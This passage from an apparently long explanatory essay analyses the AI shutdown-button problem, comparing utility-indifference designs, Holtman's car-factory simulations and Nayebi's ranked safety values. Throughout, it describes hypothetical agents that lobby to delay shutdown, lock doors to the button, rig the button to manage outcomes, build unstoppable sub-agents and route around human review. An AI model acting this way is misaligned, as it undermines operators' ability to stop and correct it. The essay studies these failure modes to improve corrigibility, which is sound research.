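The agent neglects its button because requirement 4, on obedient sub-agents and successors, conflicts with requirement 5, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N. A U_N-maximiser that expects no press takes the extra 0.01, and an agent that turns it down to keep its stop function gives up normal utility. Soares and colleagues conclude that exactly imitating a U_N-maximiser directly conflicts with requirement 4.

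The two requirements are compatible only if "otherwise" allows the agent to put some time and effort into preserving its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues ask how much, but do not answer. If the amount is zero, the result is Theorem 6. They also reject making the agent preserve this ability no matter what it takes, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

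Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new crane's stop function has a hidden fault, and each check takes 1 unit of work and halves the remaining chance. After ten checks the chance is about one in ten thousand, but it never reaches zero, so an agent that must preserve shutdown above all else keeps checking and the crane never lifts anything. Now suppose the designers count a faulty stop function as a loss of 1,000 units. The first check lowers the expected loss by 50 units and the sixth by about 1.6, so both are worth making. The seventh would lower it by only 0.8, less than the work it takes, so the agent stops checking and gets on with the job. If the designers raise the loss to a million units, the agent makes sixteen checks.

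A finite penalty therefore gives sensible behaviour in this case, and its exact size matters less than one might expect. But the designers have to choose it in the same units as U_N, which they do not fully trust. They must also decide whether the agent incurs the penalty for every faulty stop function or only if somebody presses the button. If the penalty applies only after a press, the agent can avoid it by preventing the press.

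Nayebi proposes to settle the conflict by giving the agent five separate utility functions, weighted so that the task cannot outweigh the safety values. Deference to people ranks first, followed by preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the ordinary task, whose utility is bounded. Any sub-agent inherits all five functions. This ranking amounts to reading "otherwise" in requirement 5 as "once the other four are satisfied", so the agent no longer behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed.

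Nayebi proves that such an agent meets the five requirements in a formal version of the off-switch game, and that the probability of a violation stays bounded if the agent learns the five functions only approximately. The work is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) identifies learning the five functions accurately as the main remaining challenge.

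The function that protects the off-switch compares the chance that the switch works after the agent's action with the chance that it would have worked if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent loses points for any difference. This avoids the endless checking, because the agent earns nothing for making a working switch more reliable.

However, the formula penalises any difference from what would happen if the agent did nothing, even an improvement. An agent that repaired a switch that had broken by itself would therefore lose points. This does not affect Nayebi's proof, because the five requirements do not include repair, and Thorstad also leaves repair outside the scope of the shutdown problem. But the informal definition of 2015 did include repair, which this formula, taken literally, discourages.

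## Why the agent does not prepare to be stopped

Even if the button works and the agent always obeys it, stopping can do harm if it happens at a bad moment, such as when a crane is holding a load in the air. The shutdown utility U_S rewards making the situation safe, but it guides the agent only after someone presses the button. Before that, the agent follows U_N and plans as though nobody will interrupt the work.

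### The open valve

Suppose an agent in a chemical plant has a ten-step job. It can leave a valve open throughout, which makes the job worth 100, or close the valve after each step, which takes a little time and makes the job worth 99. At the end of each step, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody presses the button. If somebody does, the agent halts at once, and if the valve is open, a tank overflows and does 1,000 units of harm.

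The chance of getting through all ten steps without a stop is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. An agent using the open method is therefore interrupted about 40 percent of the time, and the expected harm is about 401 units. Closing the valve would prevent this harm and take 1 unit of work. The agent leaves the valve open because it plans as if it will never be stopped, so it values the open method at 100 and the closed one at 99.

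All three versions of the shutdown-ignoring agent make this choice. The conditioning version discards cases in which the button is pressed, the intervention version assumes the signal never comes, and the dead-button version assumes it will still be there to manage the valve. The correction term doesn't help, because it cancels the harm in the agent's score just as it cancelled the loss of a million in the last section.

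Writing the harm into U_N doesn't help either. Even if an overflow lowers U_N by 1,000 units, the agent ignores that loss, because the tank overflows only when the agent stops, and in its plan it never stops. The intervention and dead-button versions counted the damage in the earlier example of the risky method because it came before the press. Here the stop itself causes the damage, so every version leaves it out.

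The agent does prepare for interruptions that its designers have not excluded from its planning. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance at each step of a power cut, which would make the tank overflow too. Over ten steps, the chance of a power cut is about 9.6 percent, which gives an expected harm of about 96 units. If U_N includes that harm, the agent closes the valve, which also prevents an overflow if the button is pressed.

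An agent might take many ordinary precautions for reasons like this. But it may deal with power cuts in another way. If a backup battery costs half a unit, the agent will install it and leave the valve open. And if people sometimes stop the agent by cutting its power, an agent that plans for power cuts has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

### Investing for a future that will not come

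The agent also invests as if it will keep running with its present goal. Holtman tested this in his simulated car factory, where the public presses the button after the sixth step and petrol cars then lose their value. The agent could halt production for one step to double its output of petrol cars from then on. When it was given this option in the sixth step, it halted production and built the new equipment, which it never used. Its model of the world contained the exact time of the press, but this had no effect on the investment.

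The agent also passed up equipment that would have been useful after the button press. In the third step, it could improve the line for electric cars, which earn 1 point each. An improved line making 20 of them per step would earn no more than the 10 petrol cars the agent was already building, so the agent declined, even though the line would have doubled output after the press and soon made up for the lost step. When the improved line could make 25 cars, the agent accepted, because that was worth more even before the press.

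In another test, the agent's tools for building electric cars would break at the tenth step unless it gave up one car early on to protect them. It kept the car, so after the button press it built electric cars for three steps until the tools broke and it could no longer build anything.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent with one that has no correction and so plans for the coming change. The uncorrected agent invests only if it can at least break even before the change, but it also lobbies to postpone the change. With enough influence, it will invest even quite late, because it can delay the change until the investment has paid for itself.

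Holtman sees some benefit in the agent's blindness to its shutdown button. Civil servants go on granting subsidies under an old policy until the new one takes effect, even if they know that the grants are failing. A project team may list cancellation as a risk and declare it out of scope. The team then plans no lobbying of senior managers to keep the project alive, which helps those managers stay in control.

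In a well-run organisation, though, somebody else can plan for the cancellation and set money aside for it. The agent's operators would have to plan for its shutdown in the same way, but they may not know everything the agent has started.

For example, the agent may promise to buy a supplier's output for ten years, and the supplier may build a factory because of that promise. The agent's plan assumes it will keep the promise, so it has no reason to warn the supplier that people might switch the agent off next month. Similarly, an agent running a construction project may spend its whole budget on building and leave nothing for securing an unfinished site.

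The agent also has little reason to write handover notes. If it has run a warehouse for years, it may be the only one that knows which deliveries are late and which repairs are temporary. Writing this down takes time, and the agent plans as if nobody will ever take over. It will keep any notes it needs for its own work, but these may not make sense to a person.

### What counts as a safe stop

A better shutdown utility would reduce some of this harm, but it would be hard to write. Soares and colleagues can imagine a simple shutdown for an agent that runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world. It could save its state to disk and turn off the power. The agent with the half-finished building from the first section has no equally obvious way to shut down.

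They also doubt that a rule about disposing of dangerous materials would work, because the agent might satisfy its wording in a way nobody wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". For example, an agent that may not stop until the site is free of hazards could stay on indefinitely to look for more.

It can also be unclear what the agent has to stop. Holtman imagines a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. The agent started the club, subsidises it and puts the engines in its cars. After someone presses the button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

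Holtman suggests drawing boundaries around what the agent owns, somewhat like property rights. Stopping could then mean minimising simple physical quantities, such as motion, inside those boundaries. This would be easier to measure than safety, but a crane holding a heavy load still over a street would score well despite the danger.

Carey and Everitt say an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These aims can conflict, because an agent that runs an electricity network may have to keep running it while people take over.

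Engineers already face a version of this problem in process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut these plants down in a set order. AI law is less developed. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* notes that such requirements rarely define that state. Of the forty AI governance instruments the paper surveys, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what the stop must preserve.

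### Shutting down gradually

With a gradual shutdown, the agent in the chemical plant could close the valve before halting. The designers could write this into U_S or use a prepared shutdown routine like Holtman's. Neither change affects how the agent plans before a press, so neither gives it a new motive to influence the button.

For the same reason, neither change makes the agent prepare to be stopped. A shutdown routine can close a valve, but it cannot use money that the agent has already spent. In Holtman's factory example, the agent can build a second petrol-car line that reacts to a stop signal one step late. An agent without the correction sends the signal one step before the button is pressed, so the line stops on time. The corrected agent waits until the button is pressed, and the line makes another 10 unwanted petrol cars.

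A long wind-down also recreates the shutdown problem. While the agent is taking down a building, it is pursuing U_S, and it will score badly by U_S if somebody cuts its power halfway through. It therefore has a reason to protect its power supply until it has finished. The designers could add a second button for stopping immediately and make the agent indifferent to it too. But the agent would then wind down as though nobody could press the second button, and might leave a wall unsupported.

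### Letting operators choose the moment

Operators could wait for a safe moment before pressing the button. This requires no change to the agent and may work well for planned stops. But in the valve example, the open method has no safe moment until the job is over. Operators who wait must let the agent finish, even if the job itself worries them.

Other kinds of work may have natural pauses, but operators have to know when they occur, and the agent has no incentive to tell them. Even if good timing prevented the harm in nine cases out of ten, the expected harm in the valve example would still be about 40 units, compared with 1 unit for closing the valve. In an emergency, operators may not be able to wait for a pause.

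The intervention and dead-button versions have no motive to exploit the operators' patience, but the conditioning version may have one, because it favors actions that make not being stopped a sign of success. It could close the valve after a setback, so that the operators feel free to stop it, and leave the valve open when things are going well.

A shutdown-ignoring agent may also accidentally fail Carey and Everitt's caution condition, because it sees no benefit in keeping its work easy to interrupt.

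### Building safe stopping points into the task

Designers could instead make safe stopping points part of the normal task. Suppose U_N deducts 2 points for every step that ends with the valve open. The open method now scores 80 and the closed method still scores 99, so the agent closes the valve while still ignoring the possibility of shutdown. The deduction is the same whether or not anybody presses the button, so the agent cannot reduce it by causing or preventing a press.

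Holtman tested a more general deduction, which takes 10,000 points from the agent at any step where switching to its shutdown rewards would leave it expecting to earn less than 5 points from then on. With this deduction, the agent gave up one car and saved its tools for building electric cars. It still didn't lobby, because the deduction doesn't depend on when the button is pressed.

The result depends on what the shutdown rewards measure. In Holtman's factory, they count only finished cars. If the agent sets up another system that makes petrol engines, those engines don't lower the score, so the deduction gives the agent no incentive to make sure it can stop that system. The deduction also gives the agent no reason to exceed the minimum of 5 points.

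A fixed deduction is also the same however likely a stop is, so the agent makes the same preparations whether people have no plans to stop it or have announced that they will stop it tomorrow. Designers might instead deduct the expected harm, which is the chance of a stop multiplied by 1,000. In the valve example, this is 401 points for leaving the valve open, so the agent would close it. But suppose the agent could talk people out of ever stopping it and lose only half a point by doing so. It would then do that and leave the valve open, because this would score 99.5 and closing the valve would score 99.

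Holtman saw both effects when he reduced the correction term to 90 percent of its full size. The agent considered the button press enough to give its second petrol line a working stop function, but it also lobbied to delay the press. Designers can separate the two effects by having the agent plan with a fixed chance of shutdown that it treats as beyond its influence.

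## What the agent gets wrong about the world and the people in it

An agent that ignores its shutdown button can have an accurate model of the world and still act on a false one. More learning can't correct this the way it would correct an ordinary mistake, because the design depends on the false model. That model is also wrong about more than the agent's own shutdown, since what other people do depends partly on whether the agent stops.

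### How people react to a button that does nothing

The dead-button version of the agent plans for a world where people press the button and see the agent carry on. They may press it again, call an engineer or attack the machine, and the agent plans for whatever it expects them to do. When Armstrong proposed his noisy-wire design, he warned that designers have to consider how people would react if the freak accident really happened, because the AI will certainly be considering it.

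How people react to the agent's actions can matter even if nobody is hostile. Suppose a person feeds material into a machine, and the agent's work is worth 10 if the feeding never stops. There is a one in two chance that the person will walk over to press the shutdown button, which would interrupt the feeding and lower the value of the work by 2. The agent can lock the door to the button, which would lower the value by 0.1. The person would then see that the door was locked and stay at the machine.

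The dead-button version scores leaving the door unlocked at 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 and locking it at 9.9, so the agent locks it. It does this only to keep its machine supplied, not to avoid shutdown. The siren in the earlier example had a similar effect. A designer can disconnect a siren, but people will always do something when they want to stop a machine.

The intervention version locks the door too if the designer fixes the signal in the wire, because the person still walks over to the button. If the designer fixes the person's decision instead, the person doesn't walk over, and the agent leaves the door unlocked. The conditioning version also leaves it unlocked if every walk to the button ends in a press, because it discards the cases where the button is pressed.

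Holding the decision fixed leads to the opposite mistake. An agent that considers running the machine at a dangerous speed will expect the person to keep calmly feeding it, although a real person would run for the button.

In an extended version of Holtman's car factory, people use a terminal to switch the agent from petrol cars to electric ones, and the agent obeys. Its score includes compensation for the switch. The agent calculates this compensation by imagining a future in which it ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. The people in that future try the terminal again and conclude that something has broken. After three steps of unwanted production, they normally attack the factory and destroy the equipment for petrol cars.

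The imagined attack makes the imagined future less valuable, which reduces the compensation. Delaying the real switch also delays the imagined attack, so the agent has a reason to lobby real people for a delay, even though those people would never have attacked, since the real agent does what they ask.

The agent lobbied only when its influence was moderate, with each step of lobbying delaying the switch by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step. It did not lobby when the delay per step was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. This is probably because a weak lobbyist gains too little, while a strong one can hold off the attack within the imagined future and doesn't need to start early. Holtman finds it encouraging that the effect disappears in more powerful agents, but he is unsure whether designers can ever remove it completely in real settings. They can't simply penalise manipulation, because nobody knows how to build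 a sensor that reliably detects it.

Holtman later called such motives "indirect incentives". His example is an agent that blocks the button before threatening people into making paperclips. He recommends that supervisors watch for an attempt to block the button and press it first. If they win every such race in the agent's planning world, the agent has no reason to start one. Supervisors who are fast enough in reality therefore don't deter an agent that underestimates them. A promising plan may raise the agent's expected utility above the limit that automatically stops it, before it has taken the first step. If the limit doesn't stop it, Holtman accepts that the agent has become unsafe.

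Engineers who can read the planning world could also edit it, for example by giving the people in it powerful weapons so that the agent expects to lose a fight. But Holtman warns that this may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous, since stronger people in its imagined future can also attack it. He thinks that agent would be easier to combine with the opposite edit, which removes some of people's real weapons from the planning world so that the agent doesn't prepare for them.

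Simpler measures will do if designers foresee the reaction. In the feeding example, they could put a second button next to the machine.

### Bets against shutdown

A shutdown-ignoring agent leaves some real losses out of its plan, so it will accept them in exchange for almost nothing. Suppose a supplier offers the agent a 1-unit discount for agreeing to forfeit a 500-unit deposit if it ever stops operating. If there is a 20 percent chance that people will shut the agent down, the clause has an expected cost of 100 units. All three versions accept the offer because none of them plans for a future in which it stops. The supplier now profits if someone shuts the agent down, and the agent has no reason to count that against the deal.

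Armstrong and O'Rourke explain effective disbelief through an agent's willingness to bet at any odds, so designers can't remove that willingness entirely and keep the disbelief. Their example is only a bet on a coin, but after a shutdown, people have to live with the loss of whatever the agent has signed away, and they may need it to repair the damage that made them press the button.

Holtman lists bribery and blackmail among the remaining concerns, since an agent under such pressure might fail to protect its stop button. Even a tiny bribe could be enough, because the agent in the earlier example let its stop function fail for a gain of 0.01 and would do the same if an outsider offered that amount.

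The earlier example of a bet on the button signal comes from the 2014 discussion in which Karl proposed the dead-button version. Other participants had worked out a formula that used an intervention on the button signal, and one of them tested it with a puzzle credited to Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. In the puzzle, someone is certain to press the button. A blackmailer asks the agent for 1 unit now and promises 2 in return if nobody presses the button. In a second form, the blackmailer promises to pay if the signal reads "not pressed".

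The reply was to split the agent's observations into the button signal and everything else, including the sight of people pressing the button, and to intervene only on the signal. The agent then rejects the first offer because it still expects people to press the button, but it accepts the second, as in the earlier example.

The wording of the bet affects the three versions differently. The table assumes a 99 percent chance of a press, because the conditioning version's score would be undefined if a press were certain. The intervention version fixes the signal that reaches the agent's processor. Each figure is the profit the agent expects from paying 1 now, and the true expected profit is −0.98 in every row.

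| The bet pays 2 if… | Conditioning | Intervention | Dead-button |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody pushes the button | **+1** | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| the signal reads "not pressed" | **+1** | **+1** | −0.98 |
| the agent is still running tomorrow | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** |

One participant suggested having the agent plan as though nothing else in the world depended on the signal, so that no blackmailer could base a payment on it, but thought this would be clumsy and very difficult to set up. Another idea was a rule against deals that exist only because of how the agent makes decisions. That seemed too rigid, and it might also exclude honest customers who choose the agent because it decides predictably.

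In one of his proofs, Holtman later used a condition much like the first fix. It requires that changing the signal inside the agent's processor affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. People outside must not be able to read that signal directly, although they may read the wires in the terminal that produce it. If designers could shield an intervention agent's signal in this way, a blackmailer would have to bet on the wires or the button, and the agent predicts both correctly.

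Shielding doesn't help with bets on whether the agent will keep running, because anyone can see when it stops. Designers could require a person to approve every contract that mentions the agent's termination, and that person would refuse to risk 500 units for a discount of 1. This is practical for a few large contracts but less so for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases.

### Evidence that cannot occur in the planning world

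*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalises an idea of Chris Olah's and states the general aim of the intervention version, which is for an agent to maximise one quantity while ignoring any effect its actions have through another. For example, an agent could maximise its reward but ignore what its actions do to the program that calculates the reward. It would then have no incentive to rewrite the program.

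Olah and Jessica Taylor developed a rule for the shutdown button. It cuts the button off from its causes, so the agent can no longer take account of how presses actually correlate with other events. Arbital records a suspicion that the agent might therefore give the real world a probability of zero or close to it.

Arbital has no worked example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a machine overheats half the time, and supervisors press the button in nine out of ten of those cases and never otherwise. If nobody presses the button, an ordinary reasoner lowers the probability of overheating from 50 percent to about 9 percent. An agent that reasons in the edited model stays at 50 percent, because that model holds the signal at "not pressed" whether or not the machine overheats.

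A button press causes more trouble because the edited model gives it a probability of zero, so the usual rule for updating beliefs would divide by zero. If the model allows a one in a million chance that the sensor misreads the signal, the agent will conclude that this happened, even if it has just watched three people run to the button. In the three-step model, the agent then switches to U_S and shuts down. But if it still uses the edited model to work out how to stop safely, it may inspect the sensor and ignore the overheated machine.

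The remedy is to use the edited model only for planning. Holtman's agents do this, so they never have to explain an observation with the edited model. Armstrong's random-failure design also avoids the problem, because it leaves the AI's beliefs accurate.

The conditioning version keeps the correlation between the machine overheating and a button press but uses it too early. Before it observes whether anybody presses the button, it plans as if the chance of overheating were 9 percent. The dead-button version gives both overheating and a press their true probabilities, so a press doesn't confuse it.

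The dead-button version has to predict what its machinery would do if the agent kept acting after a press. The agent has always stopped after a press, so its records from those times contain only idle machinery. The machinery might have obeyed further commands, or it might stop responding once the button is down. Both models fit the records, but the second puts shutdown back into the world the agent plans in and gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

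Holtman discusses a more general form of this problem, in which the agent learns a model of its own hardware and that model determines what happens in the planning world, whatever action the planner chooses. He expects a learning system to avoid this in most cases if it prefers simple models and has seen enough random actions. But a stopped agent must not take random actions, so its preference for simple models might have to be enough. Designers could also use a simulator to supply the missing cases.

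Even with separate models, an intervention agent ignores useful warnings. Suppose a coin toss decides whether people will press the button, and affects nothing else. The agent doesn't react to the toss, because the toss matters only through its effect on the button. A commenter on the same post agrees that the rule implies this, but would prefer an agent that responds to signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. According to the commenter, Taylor knew of a version that does this but is not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would have a reason to replace its own decision rule.

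A designer could intervene earlier in the causal chain, at people's wishes. *Stop button* builds its proposal from two hypothetical cases, one in which a human tries to press the button and one in which no human tries. One objection is that an agent that believes people never want to press the button would soon notice that their wish to stop it depends on its behaviour, and would then be in a situation its model doesn't cover. If designers instead told the agent that people's wishes will become fixed at some unknown later time, it would have a reason to keep some people as test subjects, to check whether their wishes still depend on what it does, and to defend itself against shutdown until they no longer do.

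### Interruptions missing from memory

Developers can keep a learning agent from drawing the wrong lesson from interruptions by deleting the interrupted runs from its records. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, made up a story in which this goes wrong. An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. The operators inspect long instructions before following them, and often interrupt the AI and discard what it sent. The developers don't count these interruptions as failures or let the AI remember them.

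The AI remembers only the instructions that got through, and for those, the delay before the laboratory starts work grows faster than the length of the instructions. The AI has never seen a rejection, so it doesn't know that very long instructions are usually discarded harmlessly. It extrapolates from the delays and concludes that its next batch has a more than 1 percent chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

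For example, suppose the AI remembers that instructions of 10, 20 and 40 pages took 1, 4 and 16 days, so that doubling the length quadruples the delay. By that pattern, 2,560 pages would cause a delay of 65,536 days, or about 179 years, but the operators would actually reject a document that long in an afternoon.

The developers have trained the AI to avoid serious accidents, so it looks for a way to prevent the delay. They have also trained it not to think about deceiving people, which stops it from considering the operators' reviews directly. It therefore translates the problem into an abstract network and finds a solution there, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The AI has found a way around human oversight without recognising that the delays were oversight.

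Soares says the story is unlikely and far too specific, and his main subject is deception. But the part about memory doesn't depend on the rest, because any learner that sees only uninterrupted cases has a biased sample. The conditioning version makes a similar error even with a complete memory, because it discards interrupted cases when it plans. Among the requests that nobody interrupts, long ones do wait the longest. The intervention and dead-button versions count the interrupted cases, so they make the error only if somebody has deleted those cases from their records.

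Developers could teach the AI that pauses and rejections are harmless. Soares grants that they may think of this now that he has described the problem, but he expects them to miss some of the many other clues in the AI's world that people really do interrupt it.

They could instead leave the interruptions in the laboratory AI's records. Orseau and Armstrong's learning agents keep them but record each one as the agent's own choice. The laboratory AI would then know that a rejected request does no lasting damage. If it can also reason about itself, it would know that people sometimes stop its work and would need some form of effective disbelief to keep it from resisting them.

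If the AI planned as though a rejection had no effect, like the dead-button version, it would no longer plan around the risk of a locked laboratory, and rejection would give it no reason to hide its requests. But the operators would still take days to read the requests, and the AI could save that time by sending them on a weekday when the operators check less carefully.

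## Repairs that put shutdown back into the plan

An agent that takes into account the chance that its shutdown button will be pressed will prepare for shutdown, but it can also gain by making a press more or less likely. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that incentive while still having the agent prepare.

### A constant chance of shutdown

The designer can set the weight of a press by hand, for example at 25 percent. The agent then scores its first action as

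0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a₁].

The weight stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But it now takes U_S into account before a press. In an earlier example, an agent let its stop function fail because doing so got 0.01 more units of work done. With these weights, keeping the stop function scores 75 and letting it fail scores about −249,925. In the chemical plant example, leaving the valve open scores −175 and closing it scores 74.25, so the agent closes it.

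The agent prepares for a one in four chance of being stopped, whatever the real chance is. This is wasteful if the real chance is one in a million and careless if people have announced that they will stop it at noon. The main problem is that although the weights are constant, the averages they multiply are still conditional on whether somebody presses the button. The agent can therefore "manage the news", which means raising those averages by influencing when the button is pressed, without making outcomes better overall.

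Arbital illustrates this with an asteroid that has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Suppose U_N gives 100 if the Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't, and U_S gives 10 either way. If the agent leaves the button alone, its score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. If it makes the commitment, the asteroid misses whenever the button isn't pressed, and the score is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. The agent acts as though it had cut the chance of a strike from 99 percent to 25 percent.

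Making U_S also subtract 100 for an asteroid strike hardly helps. A strike was already 99 percent likely when the button is pressed, and the commitment only makes it certain. This lowers the score by 0.25, against a gain of 74.25.

Arbital also objects that replacing one of an agent's probabilities by hand could interfere with how it learns from evidence or keeps its plans consistent over time, since an agent normally weights outcomes by the probabilities it actually assigns them.

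### Adding the value of the other case

In the 2014 discussion of *Corrigibility*, participants tried to stop the agent from managing the news by using interventions. Whichever case occurs, the agent also gets the score it would have expected in the other one:

- U_N(a₁, o, a₂) + E[U_S | do(press); a₁] if nobody presses the button
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] if somebody does

The added terms do not depend on the second action, so the agent still maximises U_S after a press. Before a press, both utilities affect its choice.

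Taken literally, this formula only halves the incentive to manage the news. Suppose the coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and U_S is always 0. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it gets 10 on heads. On tails it gets the value it would have expected without a press, which is the average over both sides of the coin, or 5. Building the arm therefore scores 7.5, while watching the coin scores 5. This agent would give up to 2.5 units of work to build the arm, compared with 5 for the conditioning version.

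An earlier formula from the same discussion avoids this by looking at what the agent could still achieve in the situation it is actually in. It values every observation at

(1 − p) × (best U_N still available) + p × (best U_S still available),

where p is a constant. After tails, the best available U_N is 0 with or without a press, so the arm gains nothing. If p shrinks to zero, this becomes Karl's dead-button version. With a larger p, the agent plans as though it might have to switch to U_S at any point, so it keeps its cranes able to stop.

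The agent may still remove the button's cable, because the formula measures how well the agent could shut down if it tried, and it can try without a cable. With interventions, the result depends on which variable the designer sets to "pressed". If it is the signal in the agent's processor, the signal appears in the planning world even without a cable. If it is the button itself, the press has to travel down the cable, so the agent keeps the cable but may still let somebody block the door to the button. If it is the human decision to press, the agent has a reason to maintain the door, the button and the cable, as long as U_S penalises it for carrying on when the signal never reaches it. But the agent then plans as if people's decision to stop it did not depend on what it does, so it will misjudge how they react to danger.

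The designer also has to decide how much weight to give U_S relative to U_N. The two functions have no common unit, and doubling every value of U_S has the same effect as doubling its weight. One participant worried that no single scale would suit both large and small decisions. Suppose the two utilities have equal weight and building unstoppable sub-agents counts as a loss of 1,000 under U_S. The agent will do 1 unit of work on a crane's stop function to avoid that loss. But suppose it decides that it must take over the world to save it, values this at a million, and expects stoppable sub-agents to lower its chance of success by one percentage point. It will then build unstoppable ones, because the loss of 1,000 is smaller than the expected loss of 10,000 from making them stoppable.

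Raising the loss to 100,000 would prevent this, but the agent would then refuse a delivery job worth 50 that carried a one in a thousand risk of an unstoppable sub-agent. The participant suggested that U_S assign larger losses to larger failures. U_S would then have to include a measure of how dangerous each project is, and it was difficult enough to write when it only had to describe a safe stop.

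### Weights that match the agent's own choice

A constant weight usually differs from the correct probability of a press. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that uses the correct probability but does not let the agent gain by changing it. The agent looks for a "stable" action. To test an action, it calculates the probability of a press if it takes that action, holds that probability fixed, and compares all its options. The action is stable if it comes out best.

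Arbital first describes a version that uses ordinary conditional averages, and the asteroid example shows that such an agent may have no stable action. Suppose both utilities are 100 if the Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can leave the button alone, with a 10 percent chance that somebody presses it, or tie the button to the asteroid in one of two ways.

| Assumed chance of a press | Leave the button alone | Press if the asteroid strikes | Press if it misses | Actual chance of a press under the best option |
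|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | **90** | 10 | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | **99** | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | **99** | 1 | 99% |

Each time the agent corrects its estimate, another option becomes the best one.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal uses interventions inside the two averages. With the weights again fixed at the chance of a press under the action being tested, the score is

P(no press) × E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] + P(press) × E[U_S | do(press); a₁].

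The agent now gains nothing by tying the button to the asteroid, because both averages use the same probability of an asteroid strike. It also prepares for a press according to how likely one is. In the chemical plant, it closes the valve if the chance of a press is 40 percent and leaves it open if the chance is one in 100,000.

The interventions do not guarantee a stable action, though. Suppose people press the button 40 percent of the time if they see an open valve and never if it is closed. If the agent plans to leave the valve open, it assumes a 40 percent chance of a press, so closing the valve is worth 59.4 and leaving it open is worth −340. If it plans to close the valve, it assumes no press, so leaving it open is worth 100 and closing it is worth 99. Neither choice is stable, but an agent that could choose at random would have a stable policy of leaving the valve open in about one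 job out of 400. That would be a good result in practice, but the agent reaches it by treating the chance of a press as unaffected by what it does with the valve.

This agent now takes shutdown into account and ignores only its own influence over whether it is shut down. The doubts about planning with a model that disconnects the button from its causes also apply to this agent.

### Three agents in a car factory

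Holtman claims to have met all five requirements of 2015 by combining a correction term with a separate rule about readiness. He compared three versions of the agent that runs his simulated car factory:

- The uncorrected agent simply switches to the new rewards when the public presses the button that stops petrol production.
- The indifferent agent also receives his correction.
- The repaired agent has the correction and the 10,000-point deduction for letting its prospects under the shutdown rewards fall too low.

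The uncorrected agent lobbied whenever it had any influence. When each lobbying action delayed the button press by two steps or more, the agent held it off until the end of the 25-step run. The other two agents did not lobby.

Holtman then let each agent build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. Building a sub-agent that obeyed a stop signal took exactly the same resources as building one that ignored it. The uncorrected and repaired agents both built the sub-agent that obeyed. The indifferent agent had no preference, so it would presumably have built the one that ignored the signal if that had saved a single car.

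The uncorrected agent chose the stoppable line because it expected the button press and the resulting losses. The repaired agent did not plan for the press, but the deduction led it to the same choice. After a press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points per step, while the main line could earn only 10 with electric cars. The agent's prospects under the shutdown rewards would therefore be negative, so the deduction would apply long before anybody pressed the button. The agent still ignores shutdown in the rest of its planning.

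Holtman also disputes part of the pessimism about self-modification. He argues that *Corrigibility* finds no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour partly because it places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. He instead puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can rewrite it, and proves that the agent then has a reason to keep its shutdown rewards intact.

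The proof depends on the correction subtracting what a standard agent would earn in the same position after a press, rather than what the actual agent will earn. A standard agent is one that pursues only the shutdown rewards. Suppose the factory could earn 180 points by continuing with petrol cars after a press, and a standard agent could earn 90 with electric ones. The correction is then 180 − 90 = 90.

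| Before the press, the agent has… | Its real earnings after the press | What a standard agent would earn | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed nothing | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| altered its own shutdown rewards | 60 | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| let the tools for electric cars break | 60 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| built a device that sabotages only the standard agent | 90 | 0 | 180 | **270** |

If the indifferent agent alters its shutdown rewards, it earns less than the standard agent would, and the correction does not make up the difference. If the tools it would need to carry out its shutdown goal break, the standard agent earns less too, and the correction covers the whole loss. The indifferent agent therefore protects its shutdown goal but neglects those tools.

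This helps with a dispute in the comments on a later proposal. A critic argued that Holtman's agent must build successors that resist shutdown, because before the button is pressed it acts just like an agent that maximises normal utility. A defender pointed to the simulation, where the agent with the deduction builds the stoppable machine. The critic is right about separate machines if the agent lacks the deduction, but the defender is right once it is added. The proof also covers an agent that rewrites its own shutdown rewards, but it assumes that the rewritten agent still accepts correction. It does not rule out a successor that prevents anyone from ever pressing the button, since the indifferent agent scores the same with or without a press.

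The last row of the table describes a flaw, which Holtman calls "virtual self-sabotage", that he found while trying to complete the proof. The agent builds a device that reads the reward function in its processor and wrecks electric car production if it finds only the shutdown rewards there. The real agent's processor holds the full combined function, so the device goes off only in the calculation of what a standard agent would earn, which makes the correction larger. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press so that it could collect the bonus sooner. Shielding the processor would make the device hard to build, but Holtman preferred to change the calculation so that the imagined agent has the same reward function in its processor as the real one and the device doesn't go off there either.

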